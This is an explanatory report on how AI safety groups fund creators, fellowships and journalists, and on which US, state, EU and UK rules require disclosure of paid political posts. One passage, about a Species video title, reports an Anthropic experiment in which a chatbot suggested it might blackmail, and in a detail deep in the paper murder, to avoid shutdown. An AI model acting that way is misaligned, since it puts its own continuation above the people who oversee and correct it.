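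Conservative outlets developed the accusation that autumn. Crozier (2026) reported in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that Anthropic's allies back organisations that warn about AI. Wang (2026) alleged in *INVESTIGATION*, a Stanford Review article, a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown through a network of political committees, philanthropies and research groups. Some of the connections are on record, such as Anthropic's funding of Public First Action. But all campaigns are premeditated, and these accounts, like Johnston's study, have to show more than a network of people with similar opinions.

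Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune that the movement was far from the single machine Sacks described. The groups on Weiss-Blatt's map use similar language, but that doesn't mean they coordinate. The same objection applies to the critics in Johnston's study.

Coxon himself became part of the dispute. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), the longtime AI researcher Ben Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fears are sincere and notes that he left two months before his Anthropic shares vested. But Goertzel argues that Coxon had belonged to an organised movement before he joined OpenAI or Anthropic, and that his exit was part of the movement's media strategy.

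The technology outlet Pirate Wires published a more specific claim in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (2026). Unnamed sources said that DEY., a public relations firm with many prominent AI safety clients, was booking Coxon's interviews. Coxon had said that he wasn't working with any outside organisation. One source said the firm had also booked Nate Soares, a well-known advocate of stopping advanced AI, for interviews timed to overlap with Coxon's announcement. If that source is right, at least one person at the firm knew about the resignation in advance.

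The sources are anonymous, and someone whose posts have reached over 100 million people has an ordinary reason to accept help with interview requests. But if DEY. was involved before the announcement, Coxon's denial was misleading, and viewers who thought he was an employee speaking up on his own had a right to know about the firm.

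## AI safety groups: sponsored videos, grants and creator fellowships

For about a decade, wealthy technology donors who feared advanced AI focused on persuading experts and officials. They spent hundreds of millions of dollars on nonprofits and grants, and many of the people they supported later worked in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. In 2025 and 2026, AI safety groups also began paying to reach the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a reprint of an April 2026 Washington Post report, describes their sponsored videos, media grants and training for creators.

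The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity, below job losses, damage to relationships and every other concern about AI.

### ControlAI and the SciShow episode

ControlAI, a nonprofit based in Britain, wants an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The videos on its own YouTube channel from 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total by April 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator in 2025 got 1.6 million views. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of SciShow, a science channel hosted by Hank Green, and that episode got 1.8 million views.

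Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, ControlAI's appeal to major donors, count 14 collaborations with creators, some paid and some free, but don't give the fees. In at least one case, ControlAI helped write the script. Rational Animations, an educational YouTube channel, publicly credited it to one of its own writers and Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, and said that ControlAI had given feedback on several drafts. That is more control than most sponsors get from a list of talking points.

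The SciShow episode, *We've Lost Control of AI*, was also open about its sponsor. By early December 2025 critics were discussing ControlAI's role. fromjason.xyz's *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025) objects that ControlAI had bought more than a short advertisement in a video on another subject: "The video itself is the advertisement." Green recommended ControlAI at the end, and the video's description encouraged viewers to contact politicians using ControlAI's tools. Viewers used to sponsors selling headphones might see ControlAI's name without realising that it had an interest in the episode's conclusion.

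The essay's other main complaint is that Green left out the word "extinction" when he read from the Statement on AI Risk, a one-sentence warning from 2023 signed by AI researchers and company heads. The essay suggests that the omission may have been meant to worry viewers enough to click, but not enough to ask questions. A more innocent explanation is that Green may not have wanted to make the claim himself. He later told the Post, "I lean toward, 'it's silly to think AI would kill us'". ControlAI had reason to want the word included, because Miotti and colleagues write that they focus solely on extinction and count it as a failure if their staff spend time on other AI issues, such as job losses. If Green chose to leave it out, SciShow had some control over the script.

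Green said that he wants viewers to hear a variety of views on AI. He pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with critics of AI hype, with Senator Bernie Sanders, and with a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. Green's regular followers could find the other side there, but someone who saw only the SciShow episode got a sponsored warning from a presenter who doubted the sponsor's central claim.

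Some of the criticism is mistaken. The essay disputes Green's statement that Nobel Prize winners signed the 2023 warning, but Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis both signed it and won Nobel Prizes the following year. It also quotes Carl Brown, a YouTuber whom ControlAI had approached about working together, who thinks the group acts as "a propaganda arm of the AI industry". That is hard to believe, because ControlAI wants to ban what the leading AI companies are trying to build. Brown and the essay make a better argument that talk of extinction could distract from harms AI already causes. The essay adds that licensing rules could shut out free, open-source competitors, which could happen even if ControlAI did not intend it.

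The essay also could not identify ControlAI's funders. In the United States, ControlAI, like Build American AI, does not have to name its donors. It invites gifts of $100,000 or more and says it isn't set up to take smaller ones. A SciShow viewer could learn that ControlAI had paid for the episode, but would have had trouble finding out where the group's money came from.

Like the industry groups, ControlAI is building a list of supporters. It reports 180,000 email subscribers and says that 30,000 people have used its tools to send lawmakers more than 200,000 messages, or nearly seven each. About 2% of subscribers write when it emails to ask them to. These figures are ControlAI's own, but they are a better measure of commitment than a count of names. With $50 million a year, it would spend about $16 million on advertisements and hopes to reach two million supporters. It would organise them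 into what it calls "a significant grassroots movement", though "grassroots" is about as accurate here as it was for Stand With Crypto.

### The Future of Life Institute's grants and advertisements

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) pays creators through grants. Its application form says it plans to spend $100,000 a month, and it had funded 30 projects by April 2026. FLI's *Digital Media Accelerator* suggests a series of explainer videos, a TikTok account for daily AI news or a newsletter about safety research. Applicants propose their own projects, so they have much more freedom than the creators to whom Build American AI offered a script.

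FLI still decides which proposals to fund, and on the programme's page it accuses AI companies of "recklessly racing" to build systems they can't control. Since September 2026 it has given priority to content about harms and incidents, replacing people with AI, and ways humans could lose control. A creator who thinks the danger is exaggerated would have little reason to apply.

Every creator who receives a grant must disclose it "in a manner appropriate for their platform". This commitment is clearer than most sponsors', but it lets creators decide what is appropriate. On TikTok, some disclosures of Katie Porter's payments ended up among hidden comments.

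FLI's largest public campaign, Protect What's Human, began in February 2026. Hardin (2026) announced in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* that it could spend up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. FLI named itself as the funder from the start. In one advertisement, it praised "the hands who built this country". In another, quoted in *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026), it asked whether the next generation would grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates "that shaped us".

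These lines are about work and family, although FLI describes its mission as steering technology away from extreme, large-scale risks. Build American AI made a similar choice when it hired lifestyle creators to talk about everyday uses of AI. FLI does campaign on chatbots and children, and its announcement quoted Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide, so the advertisements reflected part of its work. But FLI has also promoted a call to prohibit superintelligence, which goes much further than the "common-sense safety standards" in its announcement. A parent who supported the campaign because of chatbots might not have known about that call.

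FLI also reportedly recruited ordinary people for the campaign through an agency called People First, which the launch announcement does not mention. On its sign-up page, People First offers paid social media campaigns to people "no matter how many followers you have". Participants follow the campaign's direction, submit a draft, receive feedback, publish the post and get paid within 10 to 15 business days. People First's *DOs and DONTs* says the agency works with "everyday social media users" to make marketing feel authentic, and that many of them have never taken part in a campaign.

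These terms apply to all of the agency's clients, so they don't show what FLI asked anyone to say or whether the posts were labelled. But if FLI used this service in the usual way, someone else gave the participants directions and reviewed their posts before publication. That would be much closer to the $30-a-post campaigns about the cost of living than to FLI's own grants. Labels are especially important on small accounts, because followers don't expect a neighbour's opinion about AI to be sponsored.

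### Two residential fellowships

The Frame Fellowship chose 11 creators from more than 150 applicants and brought them to San Francisco from January to March 2026. It gave them funding, a studio and mentors from AI safety channels. For eight weeks, 60% of what they posted had to be about AI's effects on society. Videos about automation at work could meet that requirement without mentioning extinction. Janet Oganah, a fellow who posts on TikTok as JatGPT, mostly covers AI as it relates to work and jobs.

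The fellows produced more than 260 pieces of content with an estimated seven million views, according to *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, an account by one of Frame's founders. About 60% of the fellows later received funding or contracts from FLI, ControlAI and other groups. Even without a script, fellows could see which views might lead to more work. For its second round, Frame advertised an "Amplifier" track, much closer to ordinary marketing, that would place fellows inside AI safety organisations to spread those organisations' messages.

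Plz Don't Kill Us, held in July 2026, had fewer rules about content but stricter ones about output. Nearly 60 creators lived for free at Lighthaven, a converted hotel in Berkeley that is a centre for the rationalist community, whose members have long worried about AI. Each creator had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day, and anyone who missed a day had to leave. The videos could be about anything, as long as they were not "neglectfully misinformed" or needlessly cruel.

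The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations concerned with AI and extinction, paid part of the programme's cost. Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us* is the main account of the programme. Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center, shares funders with AI safety groups, but the article is not especially flattering. It describes, for example, a party where guests volunteered to be waterboarded. One organiser said he and his colleagues learned of the waterboarding only afterwards.

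The organisers tried hard to convince fellows that they did not have to post about AI, and many didn't. One fellow tried to make salt from his tears. Another, Avisha NessAiver, got more than six million views for a TikTok video that debunked claims about how much water data centres use, a message AI companies would have welcomed.

Ronny Fernandez, who ran the programme with the writer and sex worker Aella, said he would encourage anyone to argue against taking extinction risk seriously if it felt right to them. Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the fellows' videos and saw none that argued this. That could happen without a ban on such videos, because Fernandez and Aella made almost all the admissions decisions and nearly every fellow the reporter asked had applied because of Aella. Some fellows already cared about the risk and made videos despite disliking the format. The programme's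 guests included Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder and the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone. Fernandez acknowledged that fellows who think the organisers are cool have "some incentive to agree" with them.

The missing videos are only weak evidence of pressure. Sixty people posting daily for a month would make about 1,800 videos, so the reporter probably missed many of them. Fellows who weren't interested in AI had no particular reason to rebut a theory about it. But the programme shows that a sponsor can give creators almost complete freedom and still get few or no opposing views, because the sponsor chooses whom to invite and whom they meet.

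Transformer does not say whether fellows told viewers about the free housing. The organisers expected their relationship with the fellows to outlast the month. "If we ever need to call on them, then we can," said keltan, an organiser who works for MIRI. A sponsorship label on a video about salt would seem absurd, but if a former fellow with a million followers posts a warning about AI next year, viewers will have a reason to know that the fellow received free housing in July.

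Organisers of these programmes judge costs much as advertisers do. keltan hoped for more views per dollar than MIRI could have bought with ads. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, a 2025 plan for a paid three-month programme, estimated that each dollar spent on AI safety videos bought about 120 minutes of viewing and called this "attention arbitrage". Most fellows shrugged when Transformer asked whether they were part of a manufactured grassroots movement. One, Camden, replied, "That does fit the technical definition. Like, sure."

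Marc Andreessen called the AI safety movement a "Berkeley lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money" before applications opened. His own firm had finished an eight-week fellowship for content creators a couple of weeks before they opened. He is also one of the largest donors to the super PAC behind Build American AI, a group that does not disclose its own donors. His complaint about secrecy may be fair, but it applies to both camps.

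### The offer to Sabine Hossenfelder

In September 2026 Sabine Hossenfelder, a physicist whose YouTube channel assesses scientific claims, became the subject of a dispute about such funding after she said in a video that she had been approached. *Everybody Who Isn't "Viewers Like You"* (4gravitons, 2026), a physics blogger's response, attributes the approach to effective altruists who give creators grants for educational videos about AI risk, but does not name an organisation.

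The blogger did not think grants for creators were wrong, but thought it was a bad idea to approach Hossenfelder. American public television has long taken money from government departments, foundations and companies that want children to learn about particular subjects. The post calls people who do this work "truth-tellers", because they teach what others have already established. It calls journalists and critics "truth-seekers", because audiences come to them for their own judgement. Hossenfelder's followers come to her for her judgement, so a grant from people who want a particular message would undermine what she offers. The same pitch could have been normal for a different science channel.

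SciShow's producer, Complexly, has accepted a grant of this kind on another subject. Carnegie Corporation's *Complexly* (2026) records the foundation's support for a two-year series of SciShow videos about nuclear risk, and the foundation publishes the grant's purpose on its website. The foundation clearly thinks nuclear danger is growing, but the effects of nuclear weapons are well established.

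This comparison shows a problem with the blogger's defence. Grants for children's television are acceptable partly because, as the post notes, the topics aren't new and nobody worries much about biased judgement, whereas experts still disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction. A creator can explain how a language model works, or what happened in a documented incident, without taking a side in that dispute, but this is much harder in a video about how likely humanity is to survive. The form of the offer also matters, because a grant to cover a subject lets the creator reach their own conclusion, while a fee for reading a supplied script does not.

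### Journalism grants from the Tarbell Center

The Tarbell Center, which publishes Transformer, also pays journalists. Its fellows have worked at NBC News, Bloomberg, The Guardian and other newsrooms for up to two years, and it makes grants for individual articles. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* calculates that these grants average more than $7,600 an article and reach as much as $20,000. Part of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

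The Dossier is the newsletter of Jordan Schachtel, the adviser to Innovation Council Action whose articles featured in Urban Legend's campaigns, so its attack on Tarbell comes from the other side of the same fight. The article also includes Tarbell's defence that donors have no involvement in the journalism, a panel of judges scores applications, Tarbell's staff do not see a story before publication, and a line in each story discloses the grant.

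The Dossier's best argument is about selection. When the judges disagree, Tarbell's staff decide who gets the money, and according to The Dossier the published criteria steer reporters towards dangerous capabilities, broken safety pledges and corporate wrongdoing. A funder can influence which stories get written without editing a sentence, as FLI can with its grants. But The Dossier doesn't identify any article that a donor changed or that contained a false claim because of a grant. It says readers have "no way of knowing" about the money, yet it opens by quoting the disclosure line, although that line omits who funds Tarbell.

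The $7,600 is also a poor measure of how strongly a grant influences a reporter. It is more than the $5,000 that Build American AI offered for posts based on a sample script, but an investigation can take months of work and travel. According to 4gravitons, journalism grants usually go toward such costs without deciding the conclusion in advance. Such a grant differs from a paid post, provided that a reporter who finds nothing alarming can publish that result and still get another grant.

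### Public First Action and Anthropic's interests

Public First Action is far larger than any of these programmes. Anthropic donated $40 million to it, five times the most that FLI planned to spend on Protect What's Human. Some advertisements from Public First Action's super PACs did not mention AI, whereas viewers of ControlAI's videos and FLI's campaign could at least tell what subject the sponsor cared about.

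Industry super PACs accuse AI safety groups of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic, which could probably absorb the cost of new rules more easily than a small competitor. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, were early investors in Anthropic and are the AI safety movement's most influential donors, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Anthropic has said that every AI company, including itself, needs more scrutiny.

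The accusation is much more plausible for some policies than for others. Testing and reporting requirements might leave Anthropic in a stronger position. A ban on superintelligence, which ControlAI wants, would threaten Anthropic's business along with everyone else's. Miotti and colleagues also criticise Anthropic for softening what it says about the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised that company's safety practices, thinks many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and holding back proposals that would hurt them.

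### Sincere belief, smaller budgets and alarming titles

Many of the people running these programmes plainly believe what they say. Jeffrey Ladish, who spoke to the Frame fellows, left a job at Anthropic in 2022 to research how AI could escape human control. Matthew Adelstein, the student who defended effective altruists against David Sacks, told Fortune that rich people's agreement that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". He is right, but viewers still need to know who is paying, even when the funders are sincere, just as they would with a utility executive who sincerely believes in gas stoves.

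Some creators may not need to be paid. In autumn 2026 creators including Mark Rober, a former engineer who makes science videos, and the animation channel Kurzgesagt backed a statement calling for a global slowdown in AI. *#TeamHuman*, the website of the Team Human campaign, advertises creators with more than 300 million subscribers, though many people subscribe to several of these channels and subscribers haven't necessarily signed anything. The website has no information on whether any creator was paid to join. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that published the 2023 statement, is delivering the signatures to lawmakers. It had earlier worked with one of Frame's founders on a campaign in which five creators drew over 2.5 million views.

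The groups' defenders can also point to their small budgets. FLI's media grants would total $1.2 million a year at the planned rate, while Leading the Future reported $80.8 million in donations for the 2026 elections. Smaller projects have struggled to raise money. *The first AI Safety Creator Affiliate Program* (Singh, 2025) sought $55,000 to spread safety research through creators with small followings and had raised nothing with six days left. Gates (2026) argues in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that citizens' groups have received far too little compared with the rest of the field, though Gates founded one such group and the post was an appeal for money. Public First Action makes this defence much less convincing for the camp as a whole, and ControlAI wants to increase its own low budget. It puts its chance of winning a ban at about 10% with $50 million a year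 and about 30% with $500 million, and admits that these estimates are mostly gut feelings.

The Dossier has also accused one of the citizens' groups, Humans First, of being a front. Its *Astroturf and EA Dollars* alleges that effective altruists built the group, which calls itself a nonpartisan movement of "everyday people", to reach conservatives who would distrust effective altruism's usual donors. Schachtel's interest is the same here, and conservatives have their own reasons to dislike AI companies. Donor records and evidence of who makes the group's decisions would settle the matter better than its alleged founders' politics.

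The objection to the videos' tone is harder to answer. One of ControlAI's paid collaborations was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". The Post reported in April 2026 that most AI experts saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. Someone who rejects that majority view in good faith should still tell viewers about it, and a title like this leaves no room to do so.

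Drew Spartz, who mentored Frame fellows and runs the AI safety channel Species, told them about a video that had flopped at first. It covered an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. He replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, based on a real detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. Spartz chose the new title to attract clicks, and viewers would not be able to tell from a sponsor's label how representative it was of the experiment.

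## Which disclosure rules apply

Suppose an American nonprofit pays a creator $5,000 for a video praising American AI. The nonprofit supplies a script, and the creator posts the video to their own account without telling viewers about the payment. The video doesn't mention a candidate, a bill or a product. Build American AI made similar offers, and an AI safety group could use the same arrangement for a video warning about AI.

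No federal law clearly requires the creator to disclose the payment. Several laws nearly apply, but each has a condition that the video doesn't meet.

### Consumer protection

The FTC's endorsement guides explain how the agency applies the general ban on deceptive advertising to endorsements. An endorser must disclose any "material connection" to the seller, meaning a relationship that the audience wouldn't expect and that could change how much weight they give the endorsement. Money, free products, a job and a family tie all count. The disclosure has to be hard to miss.

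A $5,000 fee is clearly material, but the FTC's guides cover commercial endorsements. The agency makes an exception for political messages, according to the New York Times investigation reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Creators may therefore have to disclose that they received a free blender they promote, but not that they were paid $5,000 to give an opinion about national policy.

A lawyer could argue that the exception doesn't apply. The guides define a "product" to include a company or even a whole industry, and investors in the AI industry fund groups like Build American AI, so a video praising American AI would be an advertisement for what those investors sell. But the FTC would have to show that the video was commercial speech and not a political opinion. It would also have to show that it had authority over the sponsor, because its powers mostly don't extend to nonprofits unless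 they work for the profit of their members. None of these difficulties would arise if an AI company had paid the creator to recommend its chatbot.

### Federal election law

Election law requires candidates, parties and super PACs to put a disclaimer, meaning a statement of who paid, on their advertisements. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) has revised its internet rules three times without requiring disclaimers from paid creators. Campaign Legal Center's *Petition for Rulemaking to Require Disclaimers on Paid Political Communications* (2025) traces this history.

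In 2006 the FEC decided that bloggers paid by a campaign did not have to disclose the payment to their readers. The campaign would report it anyway, and the commissioners agreed with a member of the public that it was unfair to ask more of bloggers than of others paid by campaigns. In December 2022 the FEC made clear that political ads need disclaimers on apps and other digital devices as well as on websites. In January 2024 it completed this revision with a rule covering communications "placed or promoted for a fee" on someone else's platform. But it said the rule did not apply when a political committee pays an individual to create or share content for that person's own followers. Two commissioners, Ellen Weintraub and Shana Broussard, objected that the agency had "missed a golden opportunity".

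The rule therefore depends on who receives the money. A video needs a disclaimer if a super PAC pays Instagram to show it to more people, but not if the super PAC pays a creator with a million followers to post it.

The 2006 reasoning also fits current campaigns poorly. Campaigns report their payments, but often only the payment to an agency. The Biden and Harris campaign reported paying nearly $4 million to Village Marketing Agency in the 2024 election, and the agency doesn't appear to publish the names of the creators it hired. Priorities USA, a super PAC that supported Harris, expected to pay between $5,000 and $15,000 a post and let creators decide what to tell viewers about the payment.

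The $5,000 video would not need a disclaimer even if the FEC ended the exemption for creators. A nonprofit that is not a political committee generally needs a disclaimer only on messages that expressly urge people to vote for or against a candidate, or that ask for political contributions. Another rule covers ads that merely name a federal candidate shortly before an election, but it applies only to television and radio.

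Issue posts can still attack politicians by name. Barack Obama was not running for office when, according to AlterNet, Dominick McGee (Dom Lucre on X) took money for a post attacking him for opposing an extension of Trump's tax cuts.

### Lobbyists, foreign agents and donors

The Lobbying Disclosure Act makes paid lobbyists register when they contact members of Congress or senior officials. It doesn't cover paying someone to speak to the public, even when the aim is to get the public to contact Congress. An ethics bill in 2007 would have made firms report this "grassroots lobbying", but the Senate removed that provision. The act therefore doesn't require a nonprofit to report the creators it pays, even if it has to report its lobbyists in Washington.

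The Foreign Agents Registration Act is much broader. It covers people in the United States who try to influence the public on American policy at the request or under the direction of a foreign government, company or other foreign sponsor, even if the message doesn't mention a candidate. They must register with the Justice Department and label what they distribute. The act could apply to the $5,000 video if a foreign AI company were secretly behind it, but not if all the money is American.

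The Tenet Media case shows why the Foreign Agents Registration Act is hard to use against creators. In September 2024 prosecutors charged two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, with conspiring to violate the act and to launder money, alleging that the pair had put nearly $10 million into Tenet. They did not charge the commentators who made Tenet's videos. PBS News headlined its 2024 report *Well-known right-wing influencers duped to work for covert Russian operation*. A criminal case requires proof that a person broke the law wilfully, which is difficult against someone who didn't know who the sponsor was. In February 2025 the Justice Department also told its prosecutors to bring criminal charges under the act only for conduct resembling traditional espionage.

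Public tax filings won't identify the video's funders either. A 501(c)(4) nonprofit files a public annual return without its donors' names, and since 2020 it hasn't had to give most of those names to the IRS. The return lists the five highest-paid contractors that received more than $100,000, so it might name the marketing agency but would not name a creator who received $5,000.

### State rules

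News organisations disagree about how many states require paid political creators to disclose. Associated Press' *California may fine content creators who don't disclose they were paid* (2026) counts two, California and Texas, while the Times counted four in the same month without naming them. AP probably counted only states that adopted a policy specifically for creators. Washington belongs on a longer list because the Washington Public Disclosure Commission (2022) advised that paying an influencer to support or oppose a candidate or ballot measure already counted as political advertising under state law. The post must identify its sponsor, through a link if necessary. That makes at least three states, and the fourth may also apply an older advertising law to creators. All four states' rules cover state and local races, not federal ones.

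Under California's 2023 law, when a campaign committee pays someone to post for or against a candidate or ballot measure, the post must include a statement that the committee paid for it. But the law exempted violators from all penalties. The state's Fair Political Practices Commission could only ask a court to order a creator to add the statement. That can take months, AP reports, so an election may be over by then.

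The 2026 governor's race tested the law. On 15 May The Shade Room, a gossip account with 28 million Instagram followers, promoted Tom Steyer's criticism of a media merger. It added a note about the payment six days later, and campaign filings then showed that Steyer had paid it $25,000, according to Semafor. Two creators who supported his rival Xavier Becerra had complained to the commission about undisclosed Steyer posts, and some of the creators they named then added disclosures. Steyer's campaign said it had told creators to disclose and that doing so was their responsibility. The commission investigated and closed the case without fines, according to Linzer and colleagues. That doesn't show that the creators complied, because the law did not allow the commission to fine anyone for a missing disclaimer.

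The rule on reporting payments worked better than the rule on labels because it let journalists trace Steyer's money through his vendors to particular posts. Viewers didn't have that information on the day a post appeared.

Marc Berman, a Democratic state assembly member, wrote AB 1130 to add penalties. The bill passed 79 to 0 in the assembly and 40 to 0 in the senate, and it became law on 19 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1130* (2026). The commission will be able to fine violators up to $5,000 per violation without going to court first. The creator and the committee are jointly liable, so the commission can collect the whole fine from either, and a campaign can no longer avoid it by blaming the creator. Committees must also mark these payments as paid posts in their campaign reports (Nakano, *Legislative Update*, 2026).

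Stan (2026), in *California will fine paid political posts $5,000*, describes the fine as already in force. But California statutes normally take effect on 1 January, which would be too late for the November 2026 elections. The fine is also small for large accounts. It is a fifth of what The Shade Room was paid for its post. The commission expected to need one more enforcement employee.

The Texas Ethics Commission voted 7 to 0 in June 2024 to require creators to disclose payments for political advertising, after Influenceable had paid young conservatives to defend Ken Paxton during his impeachment. Net Influencer's *House bill would require disclaimers on influencer content funded by political committees* puts the threshold at $100 and calls Texas the first state to impose such a requirement, though California's law and Washington's advice are both older. Randall Erben, who chaired the commission,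 called the rule "just an extension of our normal political disclaimer rules to the digital age" in FOX 7 Austin's *Social media influencers must disclose political partnerships, ruling states*.

The drawback of that approach is that the normal disclaimer rules were written for elections. In Texas, political advertising means messages about candidates, parties, officeholders or ballot measures. California's and Washington's rules cover only candidates and ballot measures. In all three states, the creator could post the $5,000 video without a label.

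Another California law, AB 1736, is not limited to elections. The state already prohibited lobbyists from creating a "fictitious appearance of public favor or disfavor" for proposed state legislation or regulation, and from sending officials messages in the name of an invented person or of a real person who hadn't agreed. AB 1736, which the governor signed in July 2026, extends both bans to the organisations that employ lobbyists. Bonner's forged letters to Congress are the kind of message the second ban would prohibit if sent to California legislators.

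It is much less clear whether the first ban covers paid creators. A creator who reads a script is a real person who consented and may agree with every word. But fifty creators who secretly took money to oppose the same bill in the same week would give a false impression of how many people had independently decided to object. A court would have to decide whether that impression is "fictitious". Either way, the law would apply only if the sponsor employed lobbyists in California and the campaign concerned a proposed state action, so general praise of American AI would probably fall outside it.

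### Proposed federal rules

In October 2025 the Campaign Legal Center asked the FEC to end the exemption for paid creators by counting their posts as public political advertising. It suggested the FEC could protect small creators by requiring disclaimers only above a certain payment. The FEC has six seats and needs four votes to adopt a rule, but it had only two members when the petition arrived. By May 2026 it had not acted on the request, according to the Miami Herald.

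Mark Takano, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced the PAID Act in June 2026. It would require creators to disclose payments from a candidate or political committee, and require the FEC to write the detailed rules by 1 January 2027. Takano acknowledges that campaigns could get around the disclosure requirement by paying through layers of vendors. Section 17(b), the securities rule, avoids a similar loophole by covering indirect payment.

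In March 2026, Democrats updated an older bill to require creators to disclose payments for promoting or opposing a candidate. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, introduced another bill in July, which had not received a vote by early August. It came out of the same dispute over campaigns' payments to creators, and a bill limited to those payments would not help with issue advocacy. Another proposal, from an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2025), is for Congress to include influencer content in the legal definition of electioneering. That change would not be enough either, because electioneering means naming a candidate near an election.

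| Proposal | Does it cover the $5,000 video? | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign Legal Center petition | No | A super PAC pays, or the video urges a vote for or against a candidate |
| PAID Act | No | A candidate or political committee pays |
| Democrats' bill of March 2026 | No | The video promotes or opposes a candidate |
| Wider definition of electioneering | No | The video names a candidate shortly before an election |

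The petition would create an odd distinction between Leading the Future and its nonprofit, Build American AI. Federal law requires a political committee to put a disclaimer on its public political advertising, even if the advertising names no candidate. If the FEC granted the petition, a creator paid directly by Leading the Future for a video would probably have to disclose that, but a creator paid by Build American AI probably would not, even if the money came from Leading the Future.

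A California bill from the 2019–2020 session, summarised by LegiPlex, would have required people who pay for "issue lobbying communications" to disclose who funded them. It would have applied only to messages that clearly identified a pending state action or ballot measure, so it would have covered a paid video attacking a state AI bill by name, but not one that simply praised the industry.

A voluntary code would cover the video. In July 2026 Rynn Reed, founder of Creator Congress, an organisation for politically interested creators, introduced a code of conduct that would require its members to say when someone pays them, even when the law doesn't require it. The code would apply whether the sponsor is a campaign or a nonprofit. But a creator who wants to hide a fee can decline to join.

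### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's regulation on political advertising, most of which has applied since 10 October 2025, covers paid messages that are "liable and designed" to influence voting or a legislative or regulatory process at any level of government. A creator who accepts money to publish such a message is providing a political advertising service. The regulation does not cover unpaid personal opinions.

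A covered post must carry a clear label identifying it as a political advertisement. The label must name the sponsor and any organisation that ultimately controls the sponsor. It must also identify any election or legislative process concerned and link to a notice with further details, including how much the sponsor spent and whether the money came from inside the EU. Fines can reach 6% of a company's annual turnover.

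If the nonprofit aimed its video at viewers in the EU, the regulation might well apply. Authorities would consider the content, sponsor, audience and timing to decide whether the sponsor designed the video to influence lawmaking and whether the video could plausibly do so. A video praising AI would probably need a label if it was released while legislators were debating changes to the EU's AI Act and paid for by a group that lobbies on those changes. The same video would be much harder to classify if it was released when legislators weren't debating AI rules, since it mentions no law.

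Google and Meta responded to the regulation by ending political advertising in the EU. Meta complained of "unworkable requirements" and legal uncertainty, and its ban includes ads on social issues. People can still post about politics on the companies' platforms, so a sponsor who can no longer buy an ad on Instagram can still pay a creator who uses it. The creator must comply with the regulation, but the authorities lose the record that an ad purchase would have left with the platform. The withdrawal may push some sponsors towards the kind of payment that is hardest to trace.

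In the United Kingdom, digital campaign material has had to name its promoter since November 2023, but the rule covers only material about parties, candidates, elected officials and referendums, so it would not apply to the $5,000 video. The advertising industry's own code probably would. The code exempts advertising meant to influence voters in an election or referendum, but other advertising for a cause must be recognisable as advertising. A post normally counts as an ad when a sponsor pays the creator and controls the content, and the supplied script would be good evidence of control. The Advertising Standards Authority, which applies the code, can order changes and publicise violations but cannot impose fines. British broadcasting law is much stricter and bans all paid political messages, including those on issues, from television and radio.

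### TikTok's ban and the NewsGuard sting

TikTok's ban on paid political posts appears to cover issue advocacy too, since the company said in announcing its 2019 political ad policy that ads about issues were also banned. TikTok may remove the $5,000 video if the creator labels it as paid political content, but the video will probably stay up if the creator says nothing, because TikTok has no record of the payment. The ban therefore penalizes creators who disclose more reliably than those who don't, which is why one of Katie Porter's creators agreed to put his disclosure in the comments.

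Facebook took a different approach in 2020, after Michael Bloomberg's presidential campaign paid popular meme accounts to post about him. It let American candidates sponsor creators as long as the creators used its paid-partnership label. Creators can still leave the label off, but the platform's rules don't give them a reason to.

In October 2026, NewsGuard ran a sting to test how creators respond to an offer that combines money with secrecy. An invented firm offered each of 60 political influencers between $750 and $2,000 for a one-minute video supporting a congressional candidate who shared the creator's politics. In its email, the firm explained the secrecy by saying the campaign wanted content that "feels organic".

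Twenty-one creators (35%) were interested, five refused and two asked questions about the condition, according to Tech Times UK's *Twenty-one TikTok Influencers Showed Interest in Offers to Hide Political Ad Payments* (2026). The other 32 presumably did not answer. NewsGuard then held 12 phone calls with interested creators or their representatives, nine of whom confirmed they would publish without disclosing the payment. Three of those nine were talent managers, one of whom later disputed that the discussions amounted to accepting an offer. NewsGuard did not commission any videos or pay anyone.

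The title of NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026) overstates the evidence by saying that 35% of influencers "agree" to such posts. Those influencers had only replied to an email with interest. Just nine people, or 15% of the sample, confirmed that they would hide the payment, and some of them might have backed out when they saw a contract. On the other hand, many of the 32 who didn't answer may have ignored the email because they had never heard of the firm, not because they objected to secrecy. Among the 28 who replied, three-quarters were interested and had no objection. The sample of 60 is also small, and creators who post about politics may differ from the lifestyle creators whom Build American AI wanted.

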